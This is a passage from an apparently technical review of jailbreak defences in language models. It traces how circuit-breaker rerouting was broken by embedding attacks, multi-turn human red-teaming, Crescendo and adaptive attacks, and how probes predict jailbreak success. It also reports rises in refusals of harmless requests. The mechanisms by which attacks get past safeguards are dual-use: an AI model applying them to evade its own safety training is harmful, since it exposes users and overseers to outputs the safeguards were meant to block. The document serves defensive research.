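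Llama-3 already refuses most harmful requests, which makes it hard to put the model in the state it would be in while answering one. The team therefore deleted the harmful requests from the circuit breaker set and kept the answers. The model then reads a harmful answer with no request to refuse, much as if a jailbreak had already succeeded. The method needs no examples of jailbreak prompts.

The team kept a frozen copy of the original model and trained a second copy. Let $h(x)$ be the frozen copy's activations on a text $x$, and $h'(x)$ the second copy's. On a harmful text $x_s$, training reduces the rerouting loss:

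$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h(x_s),\, h'(x_s))\big)$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the original activation is $(3, 4)$. A new activation of $(4, 3)$ points in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.96, so the loss is 0.96. A new activation of $(4, -3)$ is perpendicular to the original, so the loss is zero. Reversing the activation to $(-3, -4)$ gives a cosine of −1, which ReLU also turns into zero, so pushing the activation beyond a right angle doesn't reduce the loss any further.

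On a text $x_r$ from the retain set, training reduces the distance between the two copies' activations. The total loss at step $t$ of $T$ combines both aims:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h(x_r) - h'(x_r) \rVert_2, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \alpha\Big(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\Big)\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. At the start of training, nearly all the weight is on rerouting, which disrupts harmful text. Rerouting's share falls to three-quarters halfway through and to half by the end, with the rest going to preserving the model's normal behaviour.

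For Llama-3 8B, training took 150 steps and 20 minutes on one GPU. Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 of the model's 32. Later layers receive activations unlike those they were trained to process, so a model that begins a harmful answer often starts producing gibberish.

### A prediction about every attack

In adversarial training, a developer trains a model on known jailbreaks and hopes it will also resist new ones. Zou and colleagues argue that rerouting does not rely on generalizing from known jailbreaks, because the activations behind a harmful answer are "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it".

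Zou and colleagues reason that a model can only write a harmful answer by passing through the activations that produce it. An adversarial suffix and a role-play prompt must both reach those activations, though perhaps in different ways. If training disrupts these activations, both attacks should fail, and so should attacks that nobody has invented yet. The developer would need to foresee harmful answers but not the jailbreaks that elicit them, and Zou and colleagues write that it is enough to ensure "coverage of a well defined set of such outputs".

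But covering the answers is not the same as covering the activations. An activation depends on all the earlier tokens, so the same answer can have different activations after different prompts. Let $h(p, r)$ be the activations on answer $r$ after prompt $p$. The argument requires that

$$h(p, r) \approx h(p', r)$$

for any two prompts $p$ and $p'$ that lead to the same harmful answer. If this is false, a model trained to break down when it writes $r$ after one prompt may still write $r$ after another. The argument therefore has a hidden premise, that the training text covers every internal route to a harmful answer.

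This is one of the clearest predictions in the research on refusal, and it was risky because the team published it before outsiders had tested the defence.

### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested Llama-3 8B on HarmBench before and after rerouting. The table gives the attack success rates (ASRs) in percent. TAP-T reuses prompts that an attacker model refined on another system. The input-embedding attack requires white-box access and searches for input vectors, rather than words, that make the model start to comply. The steering attack shifts the model's activations along directions related to refusal.

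| Attack | Original model | After rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| TAP-T | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| PAIR | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| GCG suffixes | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Translation | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Prefilling | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Input embedding | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Steering | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average | 38.1 | 3.8 |

Steering to interfere with refusal almost always worked on the original model and seldom worked after rerouting, which suggests that rerouting does not rely on the refusal direction. The prefilling result is also impressive, although the team used general openings and noted that more specific ones can work better.

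These improvements came with little loss of capability. Llama-3's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test, fell from 8.05 to 8.00, and its average on six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 68.8 to 68.3. But it refused 6.2% of 500 ordinary requests, up from 2.2%.

A comparison on Mistral 7B also supported the case for rerouting over adversarial training. R2D2, a version of Mistral trained against GCG suffixes, resisted them slightly better than the rerouted version. GCG succeeded on 7.8% of requests to R2D2 and 11.2% of requests to the rerouted model. But PAIR succeeded on 59.9% of requests to R2D2 and only 23.3% of requests to the rerouted model. For prefilling, the rates were 46.9% and 4.9%, respectively.

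The team extended the method to images and to agents, models that act by calling software functions. A rerouted image-and-text model gave harmful answers 14.3% of the time when shown manipulated images, down from 91.0%. When the researchers forced an agent to begin its reply with a function call, it carried out harmful actions for 14% of requests, down from 82%. These results are weaker evidence of resistance to unseen attacks because the researchers had added image and function-calling examples to the training data.

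One of their own experiments gave a reason to doubt the prediction. They divided the circuit breaker set into six categories of harm and trained a separate model on each. Each model best resisted attacks in its own category, and its resistance in other categories depended largely on how similar they were to that one. Training on cybercrime protected other categories less well than training on a broad category such as illegal activities. So harmful answers do not all produce the same internal state, and a developer has to decide which ones to include in the training set.

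### A stronger input-embedding attack

In July 2024, Schwinn and Geisler repeated the input-embedding attack on the two rerouted models that Zou and colleagues had released (*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*). Schwinn and Geisler were suspicious of the original result because, in other areas of machine learning, attackers who can set a model's input vectors without limits should always succeed.

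Changing how the attack searched for vectors and starting it from a meaningful text instead of filler raised its success rate from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama-3 and from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral. Also generating 20 answers to each request during the attack, and counting a success if the judge ruled any of them harmful, raised the rate to 100% on both models.

The rise to 51.7% shows that the original search was too weak. The further rise to 100% is harder to interpret, since the original attack didn't get 20 chances per request. A lenient judge doesn't seem to explain it, because Schwinn and Geisler read a sample of the answers and found more harmful answers that the judge had missed than harmless ones it had flagged.

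The same attack also reached a 100% success rate on Llama-2 7B, Vicuna 7B and an ordinary Mistral 7B, so this weakness isn't specific to rerouting. Schwinn and Geisler say the attack is unrealistic against closed models, whose users can only send text, and matters mostly for open-weight ones. Zou and colleagues had also called it unrealistically strong. Its success against rerouting contradicts a claim about "any attack", but doesn't show that text prompts can break the defense.

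### Human attackers in conversation

A month later, people broke representation rerouting using only written prompts. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four defended versions of Llama-3 8B on 240 HarmBench requests. Experienced red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, worked through a chat window and could not see the model's internals or prefill its answers. Up to three people could try each request, with up to 30 minutes each. A jailbreak counted only if both a human reviewer and GPT-4o approved it.

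For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated single-message attacks and counted a request as broken if any of them succeeded. They did not run these attacks on Cygnet, a proprietary model that Zou and colleagues had built by combining rerouting with other controls on the activations. Cygnet's automated score comes from Zou and colleagues' own tests. The table gives the ASRs in percent.

| Defence | Method | Automated attacks | Human attackers |
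|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouting | Disrupts activations on harmful text | 8.3 | 51.7 |
| LAT | Trains against disturbances to the activations | 10.0 | 75.4 |
| DERTA | Trains refusal partway through harmful answers | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| Cygnet | Combines rerouting with other controls | 0.0 | 70.4 |

Plain rerouting did best of the four defenses against human attackers, but the attackers still succeeded on more than half of the requests. Cygnet did better than plain rerouting against automated attacks and worse against people, so a developer could not have used the automated scores to choose the better defense against people. DERTA, which resembles the recovery training that Qi and colleagues proposed for shallow alignment, did worst against both automated and human attacks.

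The human and automated figures can't be compared precisely, because people could send as many messages as they liked within the time limit and choose among three randomness settings. Li and colleagues also did not have the red-teamers attack an undefended Llama-3, so the study doesn't show how much protection rerouting still gave. But conversation clearly mattered, since about 92% of the successful attacks took more than one message. Successful attacks on the rerouted model took 13.9 minutes on average.

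The red-teamers' comments suggest that rerouting had learned to react partly to vocabulary. Several said that the model produced gibberish when particular words came up, so they avoided those words or agreed on substitutes with the model. One said that even a harmless question about what doctors do could end in gibberish once the answer mentioned disease. If so, rerouting will miss harmful answers in unusual words as well as disrupt harmless ones like this.

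### The same answer in a different context

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues tested more directly whether the activations on a harmful answer depend on what comes before it. They used Crescendo, the attack that works through innocent questions. Russinovich had helped invent it two months before Zou and colleagues published their defence.

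They first automated Crescendo and ran it 20 times for each of ten harmful requests. It succeeded 64.2% of the time on the original Llama-3 8B and 54.2% on the rerouted version. Results varied widely between requests. On one, rerouting cut the success rate from 55.6% to 7.1%, while on another the rate rose from 52.9% to 62.5%.

The difference of ten percentage points is small and uncertain. With twenty runs per request, each success rate should be a multiple of 5%, but most of the published rates are not, so some runs must be missing from the count. The percentages are consistent with 111 successes in 173 runs on the original model and 83 in 153 on the rerouted one. If those counts are right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about −1 to 21 points, so rerouting may have given no protection against Crescendo.

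The researchers then carried out five successful attacks on the rerouted model by hand, using different harmful requests. They fed the final, harmful answer from each conversation back to the models, preceded by varying amounts of the earlier conversation. Because the answer stayed the same, its wording could not explain any difference in the activations.

To interpret the activations, the researchers trained classifiers to distinguish Zou and colleagues' circuit breaker set from their retain set. The classifiers labelled at least 99.7% of unseen tokens correctly. This figure may overstate their accuracy, because the researchers split the data by token, so tokens from the same text could appear in both the training and the test data.

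As the researchers restored more of the conversation, the classifiers generally labelled less of the answer as harmful. For four of the five attacks, the share labelled harmful dropped sharply after just one earlier exchange was restored. With the whole conversation restored, the activations were closer to those of harmless text. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same thing, the classifiers labelled much more of the answer as harmful.

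This contradicts the claim that the activations are independent of the attack, because $h(p, r)$ changed substantially when only $p$ changed. The rerouted model's behaviour is also evidence against it. The model wrote coherent harmful answers at the end of these conversations, whereas successful rerouting should have turned them into gibberish.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also put each conversation, including the model's earlier answers, into a single user message. The classifiers gave nearly the same results, and the attack generally still worked. An attacker would rarely do this, because it means writing the model's side of the conversation. But the test shows that the attack depends on the innocent context and can work without separate messages. When the researchers kept the conversation but hid the model's earlier answers, the final answer looked more harmful in some cases and hardly changed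 in others.

They suggest that each question in a Crescendo attack seems harmless in context, so the activations stay in a region the model associates with harmless text. By the last question, the model has all the context it needs to write the harmful answer and still represents that answer as harmless. The defence's training may have contributed to this. Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss to users' messages as well as answers, and in one example the activations changed while the model was still reading a supplied opening. Explicitly harmful wording, which Crescendo avoids, may therefore help trigger rerouting.

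This explanation came a year after rerouting, and people had already broken the defence in multi-turn conversations by then. It rests on five successful attacks, and nobody knows whether the activations in failed attempts would have looked different. The classifiers were also trained only on single exchanges. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers might be responding to some other difference between those exchanges and a Crescendo conversation. That would weaken the claim that the model represents the answer as harmless, but Zou and colleagues' prediction would still fail because the activations would still depend on the context.

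### Suffixes against rerouting

Rerouting held up much better against adversarial suffixes. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) describes a language model that generates these suffixes in large numbers. With 200 suffixes for each of 100 test requests, it jailbroke the ordinary Llama-2 7B on 95% of the requests, where success required two judges to agree. After the researchers applied rerouting to Llama-2, it succeeded on none.

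They then tried all 520 requests in AdvBench, and the generator succeeded on 10 of them, or 1.9%. It found 65 successful suffixes in roughly 104,000 attempts. They suspect that these suffixes produce activations unlike any in the circuit breaker set, which would be another, very small gap in coverage. The generator was trained on suffixes that worked on ordinary models, so this was not an adaptive attack.

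In Xie and colleagues' tests on Mistral, rerouting also blocked most of the requests disguised as coding tasks. Rerouting therefore works against several kinds of attack absent from its training data, as long as the attacker does not adapt to it.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks. Some defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material the model reads. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed and gave it a large computing budget.

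The attack on rerouting used reinforcement learning. An attacker model proposed prompts, which were scored on the target's responses, and training updated the attacker's weights to produce more prompts like those that scored well. The attack succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand for cases the judge had wrongly counted as successes.

This is stronger evidence than Schwinn and Geisler's 100%, because the attacker used text instead of setting the input vectors. But it doesn't measure how easily an ordinary user could break rerouting. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a determined attacker could break each defence, and deliberately did not study how much effort this took.

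They group rerouting with defences that train on existing attacks, and conclude that such training doesn't generalise to new ones. That description doesn't quite fit rerouting, which trains on harmful answers and needs no jailbreak prompts. The attacks' success rate is still evidence against the defence, but it doesn't on its own show how the prompts got past it.

Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers try as hard as they can to break their own defences, and claim robustness only if those attempts fail. Automated attacks may not be enough for this. On a selection of the defences, human attackers as a group succeeded in every scenario, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

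Zou and colleagues went further than many developers by including white-box attacks in their tests. But they took most of their attacks from earlier work and did not design any to exploit how rerouting works. They also chose the training settings using HarmBench's validation requests and ready-made attacks. The test requests were different but came from the same benchmark, so the results are weaker evidence of how well rerouting handles other kinds of requests and attacks.

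Other defences read the activations without changing them. Zou and colleagues also tested one of these, a classifier that checks every token of an answer and stops the model if it detects harm. In five of the test conditions, their better classifier cut Llama-3's average ASR from 32.6% to 6.8%, while rerouting cut it to 3.1%. They noted that the attackers in these tests didn't know about the classifier, and warned that attackers can often defeat such classifiers easily.

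Later work supports the warning. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) built an adaptive attack that often evaded a detector against which attacks had a reported success rate of 0% in some settings. The replacement they designed, however, limited their best adaptive attack to a 7% success rate. They also describe earlier attacks by Bailey and colleagues that got past several activation-based defences by making harmful activations resemble harmless ones.

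### Which part of the prediction failed

Zou and colleagues qualified some of their claims in the July 2024 revision of their paper, a month before the human red-teaming study, where they wrote that they had focused on single-turn conversations. They also helped outsiders test the defence. Schwinn and Geisler thank them for releasing the code and models and helping with the evaluation. Li and colleagues showed their results to the defence's designers before publication, and thank Zou, Phan and Hendrycks, among others, for assistance and feedback.

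The defence's designers had not claimed to have tested it in long conversations, so the restriction to single-turn conversations is a fair response to Li and colleagues' results. It doesn't account for the single-message version of Crescendo or the text attack that reached 100%. The argument for resistance to unseen attacks also wasn't limited to single-turn conversations. If the activations really were independent of the attack, the number of messages would make no difference.

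Weak evaluation was part of the problem, though better tests would only have exposed the defense's weaknesses sooner. A better search would have revealed the problem with input embeddings immediately, and a few hours of conversation with the model would probably have revealed the other problem. Crescendo was already public, although Li and colleagues note that its code was still unavailable in August 2024.

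Gaps in the training data explain more of the failures. Rerouting protected some categories of harm better than others, a few unusual suffixes got through, and red-teamers succeeded by avoiding the usual words. Adding more examples, including conversations, would probably help, and Bullwinkel and colleagues call for defences that cover multi-turn conversations.

However, coverage looked manageable only because the activations were supposed to be independent of the attack. If they depend on the context, a developer has to cover combinations of answers and contexts, so 100 kinds of harmful answer and 100 kinds of context could mean 10,000 combinations instead of 100 cases. The developer also has to guess which contexts attackers will invent, which rerouting was supposed to make unnecessary. The main error was therefore the claim that the activations don't depend on the attack, and the gaps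 in coverage follow from it.

Rerouting counts as a failed advance prediction under this report's grades, because adaptive attackers broke the defence with input vectors within about a month and with ordinary conversation within about two. A weaker version of the claim held up better. Many single-message attacks produce harmful answers whose internal representations are similar enough that training on the answers alone blocked most of those attacks, including several that had worked on most requests to the original model.

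## Whether internal signals predict success for attack types not yet studied

Representation rerouting tried to make the type of attack irrelevant by changing the model's activations. A more modest approach is to leave the model unchanged and learn what its activations look like when a known jailbreak works. If other kinds of jailbreak produce the same pattern, researchers could estimate an unfamiliar attack's chance of success before the model writes an answer. They can test this without waiting for new attacks by learning the pattern from some known kinds and testing it on others.

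Internal signals partly predict which attacks will succeed within a single family. For instance, how strongly a suffix pushes the model's activations against the refusal direction helps predict which other requests the suffix will work on. Studies disagree on whether such predictions carry over from one family of attacks to another.

### Vectors that stop other kinds of jailbreak

In June 2024, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared 25 kinds of jailbreak on Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. The jailbreaks included role-play, rules about style, requests split into pieces and GCG suffixes, and the researchers applied them to 352 harmful requests. For each kind $j$ that worked well enough, they computed a jailbreak vector from a set $D$ of requests:

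$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big(a_{\text{jailbreak}}(x) - a_{\text{plain}}(x)\big)$$

A jailbreak's vector is the average change that the jailbreak makes to the activation at the end of a request, in a middle layer. Most pairs of vectors had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, so very different jailbreaks moved the activations in partly the same direction.

The team then took 20 successful examples of each kind and subtracted each vector in turn while the model answered. Averaged across the kinds, at most 13.9% of the attacks still worked, and at most 0.4% on Qwen. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left 57% to 71% working. Each average includes the vector's own kind of jailbreak, but that was only one of the 12 to 14 kinds tested on each model, so the vectors must have worked on the others too. Adding the vectors to plain harmful requests produced jailbreaks 27% to 93%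 of the time, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector.

A small informal experiment on Gemma 2 2B, using only one forbidden question, got a similar result with jailbreak prompts sorted into communities of similar wording. The direction was the average activation on 256 successful jailbreaks minus the average when the model refused the plain question. Subtracting it cut the attack success rate (ASR) from about 60% to zero on the test prompts, including those from 18 communities absent from the training set. But the model also refused 19% of harmless requests, up from 3%.

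By contrast, ablating the direction raised the ASR to 97% according to one judge and 85% according to another. The write-up doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that the direction points from refused requests to answered ones, making it roughly the reverse of the refusal direction. Subtracting it would then add a refusal signal, while ablating it would delete that signal. This doesn't explain why the ablated model also refused 19% of harmless requests.

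The vectors from Ball and colleagues may work in the same way. If they all contain a movement away from refusal, subtracting any of them pushes the model back towards refusing, however the attack worked. The vectors would then be good for stopping attacks but poor for predicting which ones would succeed, since subtracting a vector can stop an attack without distinguishing it from one that would have failed anyway.

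The same study tested whether the strength of a harmfulness signal at the end of the request could predict a jailbreak's success. Most of the effective jailbreaks weakened this signal, but how much they weakened it did not match how often they succeeded. Hiding a request among poems weakened the signal more than most other methods did, yet succeeded only 30% to 63% of the time. Asking Qwen to act as an evil confidant weakened it relatively little but succeeded 97% of the time.

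### Classifiers tested on held-out attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested prediction more directly. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, reporting 10,800 attempts in total, and ran them on Gemma 7B, Llama-3.1 8B, Llama-3.2 3B, Ministral 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They then trained classifiers, called probes, to predict from the activation at the prompt's last token whether the attack would succeed. Some probes were linear and others were small neural networks.

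When the training and test sets contained the same kinds of attack, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on Ministral and both Llama models, and at least 70% of the time on Gemma and Qwen. Guessing would have been right half the time, because the researchers used equal numbers of successful and failed attacks.

In a harder test, Kirch and colleagues took the ten most successful attacks, trained probes on nine, and tested them on the tenth, repeating this for each attack. Average accuracy on the omitted attack was typically below 70%. Many individual probes did worse than guessing, and only a few exceeded 80%. Probes transferred consistently better on Ministral, which, they note, had no explicit safety fine-tuning.

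They also checked whether the probes had found anything that affects the model's behaviour. For a linear probe with weights $w$, they changed each activation $h$ in a middle layer to

$$h' = h \pm \alpha w$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. For the neural networks, they adjusted the activations until the probe's prediction moved towards success or failure. On 100 plain harmful requests, the strongest of these interventions nearly doubled the ASR, and the defensive ones reduced it. The defence guided by a neural network did better than fine-tuning the model on the same data. So the probes had learned something that influences compliance, even though they often failed to recognise it in a new kind of attack.

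Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. They add that a universal feature might exist in a form their probes can't detect.

### Why the results can disagree

Ball and colleagues asked whether changing the activations can stop a jailbreak that works, while Kirch and colleagues asked whether the activations reveal which jailbreaks will work. The same change could stop many different jailbreaks without showing why they work.

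Differences between the models may also affect transfer. Many of the jailbreaks that Ball and colleagues selected worked on well over half of the requests. On four of Kirch's five models, the median method worked on 10% of requests or fewer. Transfer was best on the fifth, Ministral, where the median was 26%. Perhaps attacks on weakly defended models have more in common because they have less to overcome. On Llama-3.2 3B, the best attack succeeded on only 14% of requests, or about 42 of 300, which left few successes for testing transfer.

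A probe can also predict success on familiar attacks just by identifying the attack method. Suppose one method succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, with equal numbers of each in the data. A probe that only tells the two methods apart will be right 90% of the time, but that gives it no basis for predicting whether a third method will succeed. This may explain part of the high accuracy on familiar attacks, so the drop on held-out attacks doesn't by itself prove that the mechanisms differ.

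Accuracy can also exaggerate how much a probe's performance falls on a new attack type. If successful prompts of the known types score around 2 and failed ones around −2, a sensible cut-off is 0. A new attack might shift the scores to 5 for successes and 1 for failures. The probe would still rank every success above every failure, but with the cut-off at 0 it would predict that every prompt succeeds, and on a balanced test set it would be right only half the time. Measuring how well the probes rank prompts would show whether the signal is missing or the cut-off is misplaced.

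How well probes appear to detect prompt injection depends on the clean examples used for comparison. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that standard probes ranked attacks above clean examples almost perfectly, with a median AUC of 0.99. When the clean examples were copies of the attacked conversations without the injection, the score fell to 0.87. Training with such matched examples raised it to 0.98 in familiar applications.

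Detecting an attack is also easier than predicting its success. *BASIS* (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-8B, each to recognise one of six types of injection, and each transferred well to the other five. The probes indicated whether an injection was present, not whether the model would obey it. A developer could use them to block suspicious text, but not to learn which attacks the model can already resist.

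### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Transfer could be poor partly because jailbreaks act on different signals. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the fixed markers that follow it. Arditi and colleagues had found their refusal direction at the markers.

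Removing the markers lowered the share of harmful requests that the models refused from 100% to 85.3% on Llama-2, from 96% to 58.9% on Llama-3 and from 98% to 81.3% on Qwen2. The models had read the whole request either way, so the team suspected that the models register harm at the end of the request and form much of the refusal just afterwards.

To test this, the researchers averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused, giving $\mu_R$, and of harmless requests that it accepted, giving $\mu_A$. They then looked at requests that the model had handled wrongly, and scored each activation $h$ by

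$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_R) - \cos(h, \mu_A)$$

If the two similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is 0.2, which means the activation is closer to the refused harmful requests. At the last word, harmful requests that the model had accepted still mostly fell on the harmful side, and harmless requests that it had refused fell on the harmless side. At the last marker, activations instead grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

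These groupings are only correlations, so the researchers also intervened on the model's activations. They computed a harmfulness direction at the last word and a refusal direction at the last marker. Adding either direction while the model processed harmless requests could make it refuse. To separate the two effects, they followed each harmless request with a question about whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the model's answer from no to yes, while adding the refusal direction tended to leave it at no.

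The effect of the harmfulness direction is the stronger evidence, since a direction that only triggered refusal should not have made the model answer yes. The result for the refusal direction is more ambiguous, because "no" is both the correct judgment and a natural way to begin a refusal.

Zhao and colleagues then examined GCG suffixes, persuasive rewrites and hand-written jailbreak templates, and found that some jailbreaks weakened refusal without fully reversing the harmfulness signal. This fits the 2023 finding that suffixes hardly changed a harmfulness direction. Ball and colleagues had measured harmfulness at the markers, where refusal dominates, which may explain why they found no clear match between harmfulness and success.

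Zhao's team proposed using the harmfulness signal as a detector and reported that it matched or beat Llama Guard 3 8B across the jailbreaks they tested. The detector also kept working after fine-tuning that taught the models to accept harmful requests. But it can catch a new attack only if the attack leaves the harmfulness signal in place.

### Attacks that leave different traces

The results of *HARC* on Llama-3.1 8B suggest that some jailbreaks don't lower refusal while leaving harmfulness high. Of its three jailbreaks, only the role-play prompt DAN did. A detector that measures harmfulness at the request should therefore miss PAIR and CodeAttack, which disguises the request as code. A detector that looks for weak refusal should miss PAIR.

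The patterns were less distinct on Qwen2.5 7B. DAN and PAIR both produced moderate to high readings on both signals, and only CodeAttack clearly resembled harmless requests. The patterns for DAN and PAIR on Llama would not have reliably predicted those on Qwen.

*HARC* also measured the signals while the models wrote their first 32 tokens. Answers obtained with DAN and PAIR looked much like other harmful answers, with both signals active, while CodeAttack answers gave weaker readings. The three attacks had produced different signals at the prompt stage, but DAN and PAIR became similar once the model was answering. A monitor could use these later signals to interrupt an answer, but they come too late to predict what the model will do.

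*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a probe that blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of 300 adaptively attacked ones. The probe also separated two collections of harmless text with an AUROC of 0.792, so it had partly learned to detect where the text came from.

### The parts of a role-play jailbreak

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (August 2026), Chowdhury, Chang and Li examined how the parts of a single prompt contribute to a role-play jailbreak. They wrote four role-play wrappers and applied them to requests from AdvBench and HarmBench on Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B. Each harmful request had a harmless counterpart on the same topic and in the same form. Depending on the model and collection, the models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of harmful requests without a wrapper and 0% to 10.4% with one, averaged over the four wrappers.

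To trace the change, they subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Let $r$ be this difference without the wrapper and $\delta$ the difference with it. They measured how much of the original difference remained:

$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

If $r = (0, 5)$ and $\delta = (1, 4)$, then $\rho = 20/25 = 0.8$. If the wrapper instead leaves $\delta = (2, 0.5)$, then $\rho = 2.5/25 = 0.1$. In the later layers of three models, jailbroken AdvBench requests kept 0.75 to 0.80 of the difference at the request itself but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the markers where the answer begins. This drop resembles *HARC*'s result for DAN and supports the idea that role-play weakens the link between recognising harm and refusing.

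Requests that the models still refused kept more of the difference at the markers, but still only 0.26 to 0.30 of it. Most of the difference was therefore lost whether or not the jailbreak worked, so a developer who saw a large drop could not conclude that refusal would fail. These figures are group averages, so they don't show how well the measure would classify individual prompts.

Chowdhury and colleagues then divided the wrappers into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions. Without a persona, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by an average of 38.4 percentage points, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Both parts had more effect together than alone, so testing them separately would have underestimated the effect of the complete prompt.

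In Llama, the scenario and the closing instructions depended on different components. Replacing the outputs of three attention heads at layer 15 with those they produced without the scenario reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 points. For the closing instructions, the most effective replacement was the output of the MLP at layer 10, which reduced compliance by 33.3 points. Both reductions held on requests that the team had not used to choose the components. A single role-play prompt can therefore act through several components of the model.

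The team also tried to restore refusal by shifting the activations back towards the values they have without the scenario. This reduced harmful compliance in all four models, but it raised refusals of the harmless counterparts by 33.5 points on Llama and 87.4 on Gemma. Much of the effect seems to be a general push towards refusal, as in the informal Gemma 2 2B experiment.

### What several routes imply for prediction

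Even if attacks reach compliance by different internal routes, an account of one route can predict something about the others if the routes meet. Suppose a role-play prompt changes one set of heads and a suffix changes another, but in both cases the model complies only if the refusal signal is weak. A probe that reads the heads changed by one attack will fail on the next, while a probe that reads the refusal signal will still work.

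There is good evidence that many kinds of jailbreak work through similar internal changes. Vectors from one kind of jailbreak stopped others, and Yu and colleagues found that four different attacks all moved activations away from refusal. In the role-play study, restoring the activations where the answer begins also brought back refusal.

But not every attack seems to act on a common refusal signal. Kirch's probes transferred poorly even though they read the last token of the prompt, where such a signal should have been available. PAIR succeeded on Llama while the refusal signal was active. Since several directions can control refusal, a probe may read one while an attack suppresses another.

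An account based on one kind of attack therefore has some predictive value for others, but nobody can yet tell in advance which others. Neither Ball's team nor Kirch's predicted that a specific untested kind of jailbreak would succeed. Ball's team said that attacks spread over many exchanges might work quite differently, and left them for later research.

### Training the two signals together

*HARC* took its account a step further by using it to design a defence. If attacks succeed by separating harmfulness from refusal, a model that activates both together should be harder to jailbreak. For a harmful request, let $p_h$ and $p_r$ be the cosine similarities of the activations with the harmfulness and refusal directions. Training reduces

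$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_h) + \max(0,\, m - p_r)$$

where $m$ is a minimum level for both signals. With $m = 0.5$, a request that gives 0.6 for harmfulness and 0.1 for refusal has a loss of 0.4, all of it from the weak refusal signal. The method applies the same penalty to the start of harmful answers and keeps both signals low for harmless requests. It also trains the model on written refusals.

The harmful requests came from the data Zou and colleagues released for rerouting, which contain no jailbreak prompts. The table compares the result with ordinary refusal training on the same data. The first four rows give attack success rates in percent, and the last gives the share of harmless XSTest requests the models refused.

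| Test | Llama-3.1 8B, original | Refusal training | HARC | Qwen2.5 7B, original | Refusal training | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 47.0 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 74.8 | 15.7 | 14.0 |
| Persuasive rewriting | 65.5 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 72.8 | 27.5 | 4.0 |
| Nested fiction | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 63.7 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| CodeAttack | 35.0 | 45.5 | 29.0 | 41.7 | 50.5 | 34.0 |
| Wrong refusals | 10.9 | 23.9 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 33.9 | 2.6 |

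The rows for persuasion and nested fiction are the most informative because the internal account was based on three other attacks. The defence blocked nearly all attacks of both kinds. But on Llama, ordinary refusal training had already achieved most of the reduction in successful attacks, so the account added little protection against persuasion. It added more on Qwen, where persuasion still succeeded on 27.5% of requests after ordinary training. The clearest benefit on both models was fewer wrong refusals.

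The training barely weakened CodeAttack, as one might expect of an attack that activates neither signal. *HARC* argues that the training had almost nothing to adjust because the attack's activations are nearly perpendicular to both directions. That can't be the whole reason, because a cosine is most sensitive to small changes in angle when two vectors are perpendicular. A simpler explanation is that the training data contained no requests disguised as code, so the model may never have learned to connect such requests with harm.

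The explanation also fits the larger models less well. On Llama-3.1 70B, the defence cut CodeAttack's success rate from 68.8% to 24.2%. Combining the defence with preference optimisation reduced the rate on Llama-3.1 8B to 6%, but on Qwen it raised PAIR's success rate from 14% to 35%. None of these tests used an attacker who knew about the defence. People with access to the weights could also undo the defence by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples.

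### Recognising that an attack is unfamiliar

A developer who can't predict whether a new kind of attack will work may still be able to notice that it is new. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, compare the activations of incoming attack prompts with those of each known attack method. For a new prompt, $p_k$ is roughly the share of known prompts from method $k$ that are at least as unusual for that method. A small $p_k$ suggests that the prompt came from somewhere else. Their detector averages the evidence over the last ten prompts and keeps the value for the best-fitting method:

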